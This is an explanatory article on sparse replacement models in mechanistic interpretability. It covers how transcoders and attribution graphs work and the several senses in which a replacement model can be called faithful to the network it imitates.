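# Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness of sparse replacement models

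## What a sparse replacement model is

A sparse replacement model is a version of a trained neural network, usually a language model, in which researchers have replaced some layers with substitutes that are easier to interpret. They usually replace the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) with transcoders, very wide layers in which only a small share of the units respond to any one piece of text. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computation. Researchers mainly use it to trace, step by step, how a model arrived at a particular word. The trace describes the replacement model, so it applies to the original network only to the extent that the two compute in the same way.

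### The network and its neurons

A language model of the transformer type takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Each token position has a vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token (its embedding) and passes through all the layers. No layer overwrites this vector. Attention modules and MLPs read it and add their own output to it. With $r^{\ell-1}$ for the residual stream that enters layer $\ell$, one layer computes

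$$x^\ell = r^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^\ell(r^{\ell-1}), \qquad y^\ell = \mathrm{MLP}^\ell(x^\ell), \qquad r^\ell = x^\ell + y^\ell .$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier modules. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits determine the probabilities.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes weights, called the attention pattern, that determine how much each position draws on the positions before it. The head then uses these weights to combine linearly transformed copies of the vectors at those positions. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the result, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The coordinates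 of the vector between the two matrices are called neurons. Normalisation steps, left out of the formulas above, rescale the vector before it enters a module.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. This makes explanations in terms of neurons hard to read. The usual hypothesis is superposition: the network encodes more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that this remains unproven for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also appear in networks that have more than enough neurons.

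Researchers first turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is an auxiliary network that takes an activation vector and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned stock, and many of those directions match concepts that people can name. They are less useful for following a computation through an MLP, for a reason that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out. Take one SAE for the vector before the MLP and another for the vector after it. The effect of an earlier unit with activation $z$ on a later unit with activation $z'$ runs through the MLP output $y$, so that

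$$\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = \frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z},$$

and the last factor changes with every input because the MLP is nonlinear. An experiment on one sentence may show that a unit for Polish surnames drives some later unit. It leaves open whether English surnames would do the same in another sentence, or whether the Polish unit sometimes fires and the later one stays silent.

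### Transcoders, within and across layers

The transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP itself. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{dec}\,a + b_{dec},$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each coordinate of $a$ is the activation of one feature. A feature has an encoder direction (its row of $W_{enc}$), which determines how strongly it responds to $x$, and a decoder direction (its column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. There are far more features than dimensions in the residual stream. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source library for this kind of analysis, give 32 times or more as a common ratio.

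To train a transcoder, researchers run the original network on a large body of text, collect the inputs and outputs of the MLP, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i .$$

The squared error pulls the prediction towards the true output. The sum of the activations pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The average number of features active on a token is the transcoder's L0. An SAE can have the same form and loss, except that its target is its own input.

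A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is a transcoder that writes only to the output of the MLP it replaces. When PLTs replace the MLPs, a feature's direct effect on a later feature at the same token position is its activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. The activation depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on the weights, so it provides the general information that SAEs could not.

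Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, working at the AI company Anthropic, let features reach further. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later layer. The activations at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell),$$

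where JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of all layers so far write to it:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

All layers train together, on a loss that again joins reconstruction error to a penalty for activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\right).$$

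Here $W_{dec,i}^\ell$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$. The activation is multiplied by the length of this vector because training could otherwise avoid the penalty, without changing the output, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoders to compensate. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then flattens at 1. A strongly active feature is therefore penalised hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of active features. The constant $c$ sets how soon the curve flattens. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features and an L0 of 88; the largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million and an L0 of 235.

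Crossing layers allows simpler explanations. In many transformers the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a network has to keep amplifying information for later layers to pick it up. PLTs reproduce this amplification as a series of near-identical features, which a CLT can combine into one. However, a CLT needs more parameters. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs (its first layer has none), so a set of PLTs needs 17 encoder and 17 decoder matrices, while a CLT with as many features per layer needs 17 encoders and 153 decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take roughly 3,844 hours on an H100 processor.

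### From transcoder to replacement model

When the replacement model runs on a text, attention works as usual. At each layer, the encoder computes features from the current residual stream, and the sum of the decoders' contributions enters the stream in place of the original MLP's output. After the first replaced layer, the transcoder's inputs therefore contain its own earlier errors, although it was trained only on data from the intact network. These errors can compound, and even the best 18-layer replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

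Two measures recur in reports on such models. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) concerns activations:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\sum \|y - \bar{y}\|^2},$$

where the sums run over many tokens and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and a transcoder that always predicted the average would have an FVU of 1. If the inputs come from the intact network, as they do in training, the FVU takes no account of compounding. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence concerns predictions. For a network that assigns probability $P(t)$ to token $t$ and a replacement that assigns $Q(t)$, it is

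$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It picks up differences that a comparison of top choices misses. If the network gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both prefer the same token, yet the divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms).

A replacement model that departs from the original on half of the prompts is a poor guide to what the original did on any one of them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore construct a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original network on that prompt and store its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and, for every layer and token position, the reconstruction error $e = y - \hat{y}$. The local model uses the stored patterns and denominators instead of recomputing them, so neither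 changes when the residual stream does. It also adds each stored error to the output of its layer as a constant, which gives $\hat{y} + e = y$.

All activations and logits of the local model now equal those of the original network on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because a badly trained one would also produce it, with more of the output coming from the constants. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function around one point and diverges from it further away.

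### Attribution graphs and error nodes

In the local replacement model the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds of the features. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, and this makes it possible to divide up the causes of a feature's activity exactly. The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each position, the reconstruction errors and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

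$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t} .$$

The sum runs over the layers $\ell$ that the source writes to before the target reads. $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ is a matrix of partial derivatives that maps what the source writes at layer $\ell$, at its own token position, to its effect at the point where the target reads. Ameisen and colleagues compute this matrix with the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation denominators held constant, so it includes routes along the residual stream and through the attention heads but excludes any route through another feature. The dot product of the mapped output with the target's encoder direction gives the strength of the connection, which is then multiplied by the source's activation $a_s$ on the prompt.

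A feature's incoming edges add up to its preactivation, the number that JumpReLU compares with the threshold. Suppose a feature receives 3.0 from one earlier feature, −0.7 from another, 1.2 from a token embedding and 0.5 from an error node. These edges account for its entire preactivation of 4.0, although the source of the error node's 0.5 remains unknown.

An error node represents the stored difference $e$ for one layer and one token position. It has outgoing edges in the graph but no incoming ones, because the transcoder does not explain how the difference arose. Error nodes are sometimes a small part of the graph and sometimes most of it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and they could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

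One of the researchers' clearer graphs is for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote the matching initial in the right place, and these feed features for saying "DAG" and the logit. The word "National" has little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. The graph can therefore show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that position. A full graph can contain millions of edges even for a short prompt, so readers nearly always see a pruned version, which at the default settings has about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

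### From describing activations to imitating a computation

The move from SAEs to transcoders made circuits much easier to analyse, but it also changed what can go wrong. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the Anthropic group, Olah (2025) concedes that he underestimated this change at the time. An SAE describes the contents of an activation vector. If each unit has one meaning and the units together account for the vector, the description is valid, though it may be awkward for understanding what the network does next. A transcoder replaces a function, and many different functions give the same results on a limited set of inputs.

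A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output on all of its training text while reading a different input direction from the MLP. Suppose that two directions in the residual stream, $p$ and $q$, always occur together and at equal strength in the training text, and that the MLP responds only to $p$. A transcoder feature that reads $q$ can then reproduce the MLP's output without error. However, its attribution graphs will attribute the output to whatever wrote $q$, and on an input that contains $p$ without $q$, the MLP will respond and the feature will not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT with zero error on its training distribution might still have learned a fundamentally different function.

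A replacement model's computation can differ only so much from the network's. Olah draws an analogy to sorting algorithms. There are many, but any that had to agree on the state of memory after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm. A transcoder is similarly constrained because it must match the network at each layer using only one nonlinear step. The argument seems strongest for per-layer transcoders (PLTs). In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature at layer 1 can write directly to the MLP output of layer 10, whereas the network's own layer 10 MLP must compute that output from its input. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT's causal structure differs from the network's.

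Researchers use "faithful" to mean different things when describing these models. Dunefsky and colleagues call the squared reconstruction error "faithfulness loss", but they score a trained transcoder by how much the network's next-token predictions worsen when the transcoder replaces the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that the replacement uses the same mechanisms as the original, which they measure by comparing how the local replacement model and the original respond to perturbations. For circuits, Barez and colleagues report that "faithful" commonly means both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. Readers therefore need to check what a paper's experiments have shown to match: the final outputs, the intermediate activations, the local gradients, the responses to changed inputs or activations, or the causal paths by which one feature produces another.

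## Five ways a replacement can agree with a network

Each kind of agreement holds only for a stated set of inputs or edits. In the definitions below, $N$ is the network, $R$ is the replacement model, and $D$ is a stated set of texts, such as a held-out sample of the training corpus. The definitions all require exact equality, which trained replacements only approximate, so a paper also has to report how large the remaining difference is.

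### Outputs and activations

Output agreement on $D$ means that the two models assign the same probabilities to the next token:

$$N(p) = R(p) \quad \text{for every text } p \in D .$$

The average KL divergence over $D$ measures how far a replacement falls short of this. A looser measure is the share of texts on which both models give the same token the highest probability.

Activation agreement on $D$ concerns the MLP outputs inside the models:

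$$y_N^\ell(p) = y_R^\ell(p) \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every } p \in D .$$

Activation agreement at every layer implies output agreement. The two models share their embeddings, attention modules and final map to the logits, so if their MLP outputs are also equal, their logits must be equal.

A reconstruction error computed on the network's own activations does not measure how errors compound across layers, so it establishes activation agreement only if it is zero at every layer. In that case the first transcoder produces the right output, which gives the next one the right input, and so on up to the last layer.

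Output agreement does not imply activation agreement, because errors at two layers can cancel, or an error can lie in a direction that no later component reads. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) replaced the MLPs of Google's Gemma 3 4B with pruned versions that kept only some of the original neurons. Without further training, these had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. Applying a trained linear map to the pruned output brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, but the FVU stayed substantially higher than theirs. Extra terms in the reconstruction lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. The pruned neurons with the linear map therefore matched the model's outputs better than transcoders did, despite matching its activations less well. The paper concludes that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's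 behaviour.

Some sparse autoencoders are trained only to preserve the network's final predictions, with no penalty for misrepresenting its activations. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), their features vary with the random seed, and the computation follows a different path through the network than the original does.

### Gradients

The Jacobian of a layer at an input $x$ is its matrix of partial derivatives. The entry $J_{ij}$ gives the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. A transcoder (TC) has gradient agreement with the MLP it replaces if

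$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}}(x) = J_{\mathrm{TC}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X ,$$

where $X$ is the set of vectors that enter the MLP on the texts in $D$. Researchers can measure closeness by Jacobian alignment, the cosine similarity of the two matrices when each is treated as one long vector:

$$\cos(J, J') = \frac{\sum_{ij} J_{ij} J'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} J_{ij}'^2}} .$$

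Alignment ignores size. A transcoder whose derivatives are all twice as large as the MLP's still scores 1.

Olah gives a reason why derivatives should reveal more about a mechanism than outputs do. The obvious place to look for a layer's mechanism is its weights, but many sets of weights implement the same layer. One can reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. The Jacobian stays the same under such changes. For a ReLU layer it is a sum over the neurons active at $x$,

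$$J(x) = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} w_i^{out} \left(w_i^{in}\right)^{\!\top},$$

and so it records which input directions drive which output directions at that point.

Three constructed illustrations show how gradients, counterfactual responses and paths can differ when everything else matches. None of them describes a trained model. Take first a layer $f$ and a replacement $g$ that swaps its two outputs:

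$$f(x) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g(x) = \big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)\big).$$

Suppose that $x_1 = x_2 > 0$ in all the data. Then $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every data point, and a reconstruction error cannot tell them apart. Their Jacobians there are

$$J_f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_g = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

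which have a cosine similarity of 0. At $(1, 0)$, a point outside the data, $f$ gives $(1, 0)$ and $g$ gives $(0, 1)$.

The two Jacobians agree along one direction. If both inputs rise together, both outputs rise together in either layer. The data vary only in this direction, and agreement on the data fixes derivatives only along directions in which the data vary. If the data filled a small region around a point in all directions, equal outputs would force equal Jacobians there. A text corpus supplies only a finite number of activation vectors, and matching outputs at those points alone does not fix any derivative. In practice, any constraint on the derivatives comes from limits on how much the transcoder's function can bend between neighbouring points.

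Gradient agreement does not imply activation agreement either. For example, adding a constant vector to a layer's output makes every output wrong without changing any derivative.

### Changed inputs and edited activations

Counterfactual agreement extends the comparison beyond what the network meets in ordinary use. Let $E$ be a stated set of edits. An edit can swap a text for one outside $D$, add a vector to the residual stream, or overwrite an activation. If $N_e(p)$ and $R_e(p)$ are the results that the two models compute under edit $e$, counterfactual agreement on $E$ means

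$$N_e(p) = R_e(p) \quad \text{for every } e \in E \text{ and every } p \in D .$$

The results may be the final outputs or the activations at later layers, and anyone claiming agreement should specify which. Gradient agreement is the limiting case in which $E$ contains only edits to one layer's input, and these edits are so small that only the first derivative matters.

The second illustration uses the same layer $f$, but both inputs now range freely from 0 to 1. The replacement adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 10)$ to the first output. This extra term and its derivative are zero on all the data, so the outputs agree exactly and the gradients agree in every direction. At $x_1 = 12$, though, the first output is 14 in the replacement and 12 in the original. Training would not remove the extra unit, because it never fires on the data and so adds nothing to the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty.

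No finite amount of testing on familiar data can rule out such a case. Ameisen and colleagues hope to make it rarer by training on a broad range of text and requiring the replacement to match the network at each layer.

A test with edits must also make the same edit in both models. This is simple for a new text or an added vector, since the two models share a vocabulary and a residual stream. But a feature exists only in the transcoder, so to inhibit it in the network, researchers have to translate the edit into a change along the feature's decoder directions. The result of the test depends partly on how they do this.

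### Causal paths

Path agreement concerns the route by which one intermediate quantity produces another. Choose quantities $q_1, \dots, q_k$ that have a counterpart in both models, in the order in which the models compute them, ending with the output. Let $q_j(p;\, S \leftarrow c)$ be the value of $q_j$ on text $p$ when a researcher fixes the earlier quantities in the set $S$ at the values $c$ and lets the rest run as usual. Path agreement means

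$$q_j^N(p;\, S \leftarrow c) = q_j^R(p;\, S \leftarrow c)$$

for every $q_j$, every set $S$ of earlier quantities, every $c$ in a stated range and every $p \in D$. If $S$ is empty, this reduces to activation and output agreement on the chosen quantities, so path agreement implies both. It is also a demanding form of counterfactual agreement, with edits that fix each intermediate quantity separately and in combination.

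The third illustration shows why such edits are necessary. A network computes two quantities from an input $x$, one after the other:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad v = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1).$$

A replacement computes $u$ in the same way but computes $v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ directly from $x$. The two models agree on $u$ and $v$ for every possible $x$, so the derivative of $v$ with respect to $x$ is also the same wherever it exists. But if $u is set to 0 while $x = 3$, $v$ drops from 2 to 0 in the network, because $v$ depends on $u$ there, and stays at 2 in the replacement. An attribution graph of the replacement would have an edge from $x$ to $v$ and none from $u$ to $v$, although in the network $x$ affects $v$ only through $u$.

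A CLT can make this error because a feature that reads $x$ at the first layer can also write to the MLP output of the second. Anthropic-style training on a small Boolean network with hand-set weights did produce transcoders with this error. A PLT can make it too, because no layer overwrites the residual stream and $x$ may still be readable at the second layer, next to $u$. A PLT feature there can read $x$ instead of $u$ and reproduce $v$ on every input. Comparing gradients at the second layer would reveal the PLT's error, since the MLP's derivatives with respect to $x$ and $u$ are $(0, 1)$ when $v$ is active and the transcoder's are $(1, 0)$. This comparison does not apply directly to a CLT, because its reconstruction of one MLP output depends on what its features read at several layers.

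Tests of paths can also be less informative than they look. Suppose that in an attribution graph, feature A excites feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a token. Ameisen and colleagues point out that inhibiting A in the network while holding attention patterns fixed is almost bound to weaken B. The link from A to B is a fixed linear product of A's decoder directions and B's encoder direction, so the experiment largely repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. Only the effects on C and the token test whether the network passes the change on as the graph predicts.

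### What researchers call faithful

A replacement has behavioural faithfulness if its outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs, and mechanistic faithfulness if it produces them by the same computation. Many papers write "faithful" without either qualifier. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], uses "faithfulness" for how well each transcoder fits its own MLP and "end-to-end faithfulness" for how closely the generated images match the original model's when transcoders replace all 32 MLPs at once. The first is activation agreement and the second is output agreement, and neither concerns paths.

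The distinction matters when a paper draws conclusions about circuits. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compares circuits in language models of four sizes and finds that the circuits it calls extractive are absent from the smallest model. A poor transcoder could have hidden them, but the paper rules this out because the replacement model chose the same top token as the original in 98.7% of cases. A score that high makes a gross failure of the transcoder less likely, but it cannot rule out that the transcoder hid these circuits. The replacement that skips $u$ agrees with its network in 100% of cases, and its graph still lacks a step that the network performs.

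An older usage comes from work that explains a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that suffices for it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if researchers can ablate all the connections outside it, overwriting them with uninformative values, without changing the network's performance on the task. The criterion is that the whole network and a reduced version of it agree in their outputs. Agreement is stronger evidence here than it would be for a transcoder, because a circuit consists of the network's own parts rather than parts trained to imitate them.

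Even so, the scores depend on the details of the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* identifies six ways in which ablation experiments differ and re-examines three published circuits. Two of them were much less faithful than reported when tested with a more precise method. One handles indirect object identification, which means completing a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". The other completes the documentation of Python functions.

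Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by responses to perturbations, which tests counterfactual agreement and gives a matter of degree, but they sometimes apply a different standard. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their PLTs show a path of seven Copenhagen features that activate one another in sequence, while their CLT has Copenhagen features only at layer 1. Features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforce each other in the PLT graph but not in the CLT graph. The researchers write that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful if the network also contains this interaction. Under this standard, a missing path is a fault regardless of the perturbation results.

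Olah asks whether a transcoder captures "the true mechanisms" of the network. He expects the answer to be a matter of degree in practice, and he separates it from simplicity. A transcoder might break one continuous quantity into many separate features and still describe the mechanism correctly, though clumsily. Such a description is harder to follow, but it doesn't mislead the reader as an unfaithful one does. Olah doesn't offer a single test for whether a transcoder has captured the true mechanisms, and he uses gradient agreement as a partial substitute.

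Under the strictest usage, path agreement, a circuit is faithful if the features it marks as causes correspond to the intermediate computations that ablating the network's own components would reveal. The replacement that skips $u$ fails this test. Under Ameisen and colleagues' definition, it would pass or fail depending on whether the set of perturbations included a change to $u$ alone.

### Causal abstraction

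These definitions all depend on a correspondence between a network and a simpler description of it. The theory of causal abstraction deals with such correspondences in general, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability. Their basic object is a causal model, a set of variables with a mechanism for each that computes its value from the others. The network is a low-level causal model, and the proposed explanation, which they usually imagine as an algorithm $A$, is a high-level one. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm abstracts the network if intervening first and translating afterwards gives the same result as translating first and intervening afterwards:

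$$\tau\big(N_i(p)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}(p) \quad \text{for every intervention } i \text{ in a stated set.}$$

Here $N_i(p)$ stands for the full state of the network under the intervention, including its inner activations.

Geiger and colleagues treat purely behavioural evaluation as the smallest case of this scheme, in which the high-level model has only two variables, an input and the output it causes. Output agreement is an example of this case. A replacement model with thousands of features implies a separate causal claim about each feature, and path agreement requires all of these claims to hold. Ameisen and colleagues consider their method close in spirit to causal abstraction. The main difference is that work on causal abstraction usually starts from a particular task and a hypothesis about it, while transcoders learn their features without either.

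Exact causal abstraction either holds between two models or does not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to this because one interpretation may capture a network's behaviour better than another, and argues for additional frameworks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that, in practice, research on large networks aims at approximate abstraction. A common measure is interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy the activations that supposedly encode one variable from one run into the other. They then make the corresponding change in the algorithm and count how often its output matches the network's.

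A high score can come from the translation $\tau$ instead of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if $\tau$ can be any function, then any network maps perfectly onto any algorithm. The proof needs only weak assumptions, roughly that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can produce every output. In the paper's experiments, language models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification when the maps were flexible enough.

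The usual safeguard is to allow only linear maps, on the assumption that networks encode information along directions. The evidence for this assumption is decent but not conclusive. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can use clearly non-linear codes, but that nobody had yet found one for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

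Replacement models are less exposed to this problem than hypotheses that researchers fit to a network afterwards. A replacement model and the original network have the same residual stream, so a test can add the same vector to each and compare the results without a learned translation. But researchers regain this freedom when they interpret a graph. Ameisen and colleagues often merge related features by hand, and they typically try interventions at several layers and keep the layer with the largest effect. Both choices make it easier for a proposed mechanism to pass a test.

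### More than one explanation can pass

More than one explanation may pass the same test, even a strict one. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in this sense. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network is small enough for a computer to try every circuit in it.

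They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had on average 535.8 consistent interpretations, meaning ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that fit their activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings between algorithm and network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, a form of counterfactual agreement. These included mappings for both algorithms, although the two algorithms prescribe different intermediate steps.

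When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one. This is a problem for transcoders, because sparsity is the main property their training rewards besides accuracy.

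These networks compute functions with only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, whereas a language model's transcoders have to fit vast numbers of varied activations at every layer. One experiment suggests that such demands reduce the number of valid explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number fell as they went from one gate to four, after which the trend was no longer statistically significant. It is unknown how this effect compares, in a real language model, with the increase in valid explanations as networks get larger. The researchers also note that interchange intervention accuracy only partly implements causal abstraction, which in full requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, including those it leaves out.

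### Whether prediction is enough

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that uniqueness may not matter. If several explanations all predict what a network will do and help people control it, one could use any of them. They recall an earlier dispute about distributed alignment search, a method for finding the part of activation space that encodes a variable. Critics objected that its interventions might work through normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders answered, among other things, that the explanations still allowed prediction and control.

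People who discuss transcoders disagree in the same way. On one view, an unfaithful circuit does harm only if it leads to wrong predictions about inputs unlike the training data, so a critic who calls a replacement unfaithful should produce an input where its prediction is wrong. This turns a vague complaint into an experiment, and it would catch both the swapped layer and the layer with the extra unit. On the opposing view, good predictions on unfamiliar inputs are necessary but not sufficient. Two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication, but a description of how one works would be false of the other. People build replacement models to learn how a network reached its answer, and they could get the answer itself by running the network.

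The replacement that skips $u$ is a test case for the two views. No input reveals its error, so the error doesn't matter to someone interested only in predictions from text. But researchers also use attribution graphs to decide where to intervene. If they trusted this graph, they would expect deleting $u$ to leave $v$ unchanged, but in the network $v$ would disappear. If the unfamiliar conditions include edits, much of the disagreement between the two views goes away, because counterfactual tests then cover differences in path that an edit can reveal. Some questions are still about the steps themselves, such as whether a model that solves a sum carries out the intermediate calculations or recalls a memorised result. Answering these questions requires path agreement, even if every output of the model is predictable.

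## Experiments that compare final outputs

The most direct check on a replacement model is a substitution test. Researchers replace one or more MLPs with transcoders, run the altered network on a set of texts, and compare its predictions with the original network's. They may measure the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions, or compare their losses, most likely next tokens, or scores on a task.

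The loss is the average of $-\log P(t)$ over the tokens $t$ that actually come next in the text, measured in nats. If a substitution raises the loss by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the true next tokens falls by about 10%. Because the loss compares each model with the text, it can miss disagreements between the two models. Suppose the intact network gives the true token a probability of 0.8 at one position and 0.2 at another, while the replacement gives 0.2 and 0.8. Both have an average loss of 0.92 nats, even though they disagree badly at both positions. KL divergence would detect the disagreement. A task score can also stay the same when the models' outputs differ.

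### One layer or every layer

If researchers replace only the MLP at layer $\ell$, the earlier layers are intact, so the transcoder $T^\ell$ receives the exact input $x^\ell$, the kind it was trained on. Its reconstruction error is the only error introduced. The network's original later layers then process a slightly altered residual stream.

If transcoders replace every MLP, each one after the first receives an altered input $\hat{x}^\ell$ in place of $x^\ell$. For a per-layer transcoder, the gap between the original MLP output and its substitute is then

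$$\mathrm{MLP}^\ell(x^\ell) - T^\ell(\hat{x}^\ell) = \big[\mathrm{MLP}^\ell(x^\ell) - T^\ell(x^\ell)\big] + \big[T^\ell(x^\ell) - T^\ell(\hat{x}^\ell)\big].$$

Training minimises $\mathrm{MLP}^\ell(x^\ell) - T^\ell(x^\ell)$, the error on the intact network's activations. It doesn't limit $T^\ell(x^\ell) - T^\ell(\hat{x}^\ell)$, the change in the transcoder's output caused by errors from earlier layers. The attention modules also receive the altered stream, so they may draw information from the wrong positions. Good scores for individual layers therefore don't guarantee a good score when all the layers are replaced together.

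### Replacing a single MLP

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues published the first detailed results for transcoders, testing one layer at a time. They used layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 15 of both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, open language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained several transcoders with different sparsity penalties, substituted each for the MLP, and measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. They did the same with SAEs trained on the MLP's outputs.

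At similar L0, the transcoders' losses were equal to or lower than the SAEs' in all three models. Even equal losses favour the transcoder, because it has to compute the MLP's output from the input, while an SAE receives the true output and only has to copy it. The gap seemed to widen in the larger models, but the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used it for the SAEs as well, which may have made the SAEs perform worse.

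This test is hard to fail, though. As a lower bound on performance, Dunefsky and colleagues also replaced each MLP's output with its average over the dataset, which removes everything the layer computes about a particular text. In their plots, this adds at most about a tenth of a nat to the loss. The model can predict nearly as well using its other layers, so a transcoder could miss much of what its MLP does and still appear close to the original. For a separate comparison of how interpretable the features are, the researchers picked a transcoder and an SAE for Pythia-410M that performed similarly. The transcoder had an L0 of 44.04 and a loss of 3.35 nats, and the SAE, this time trained on the MLP's inputs, had an L0 of 47.85 and a loss of 3.36. Such small differences can be used to rank two methods, but they are little help in judging how much of the layer's computation either has captured.

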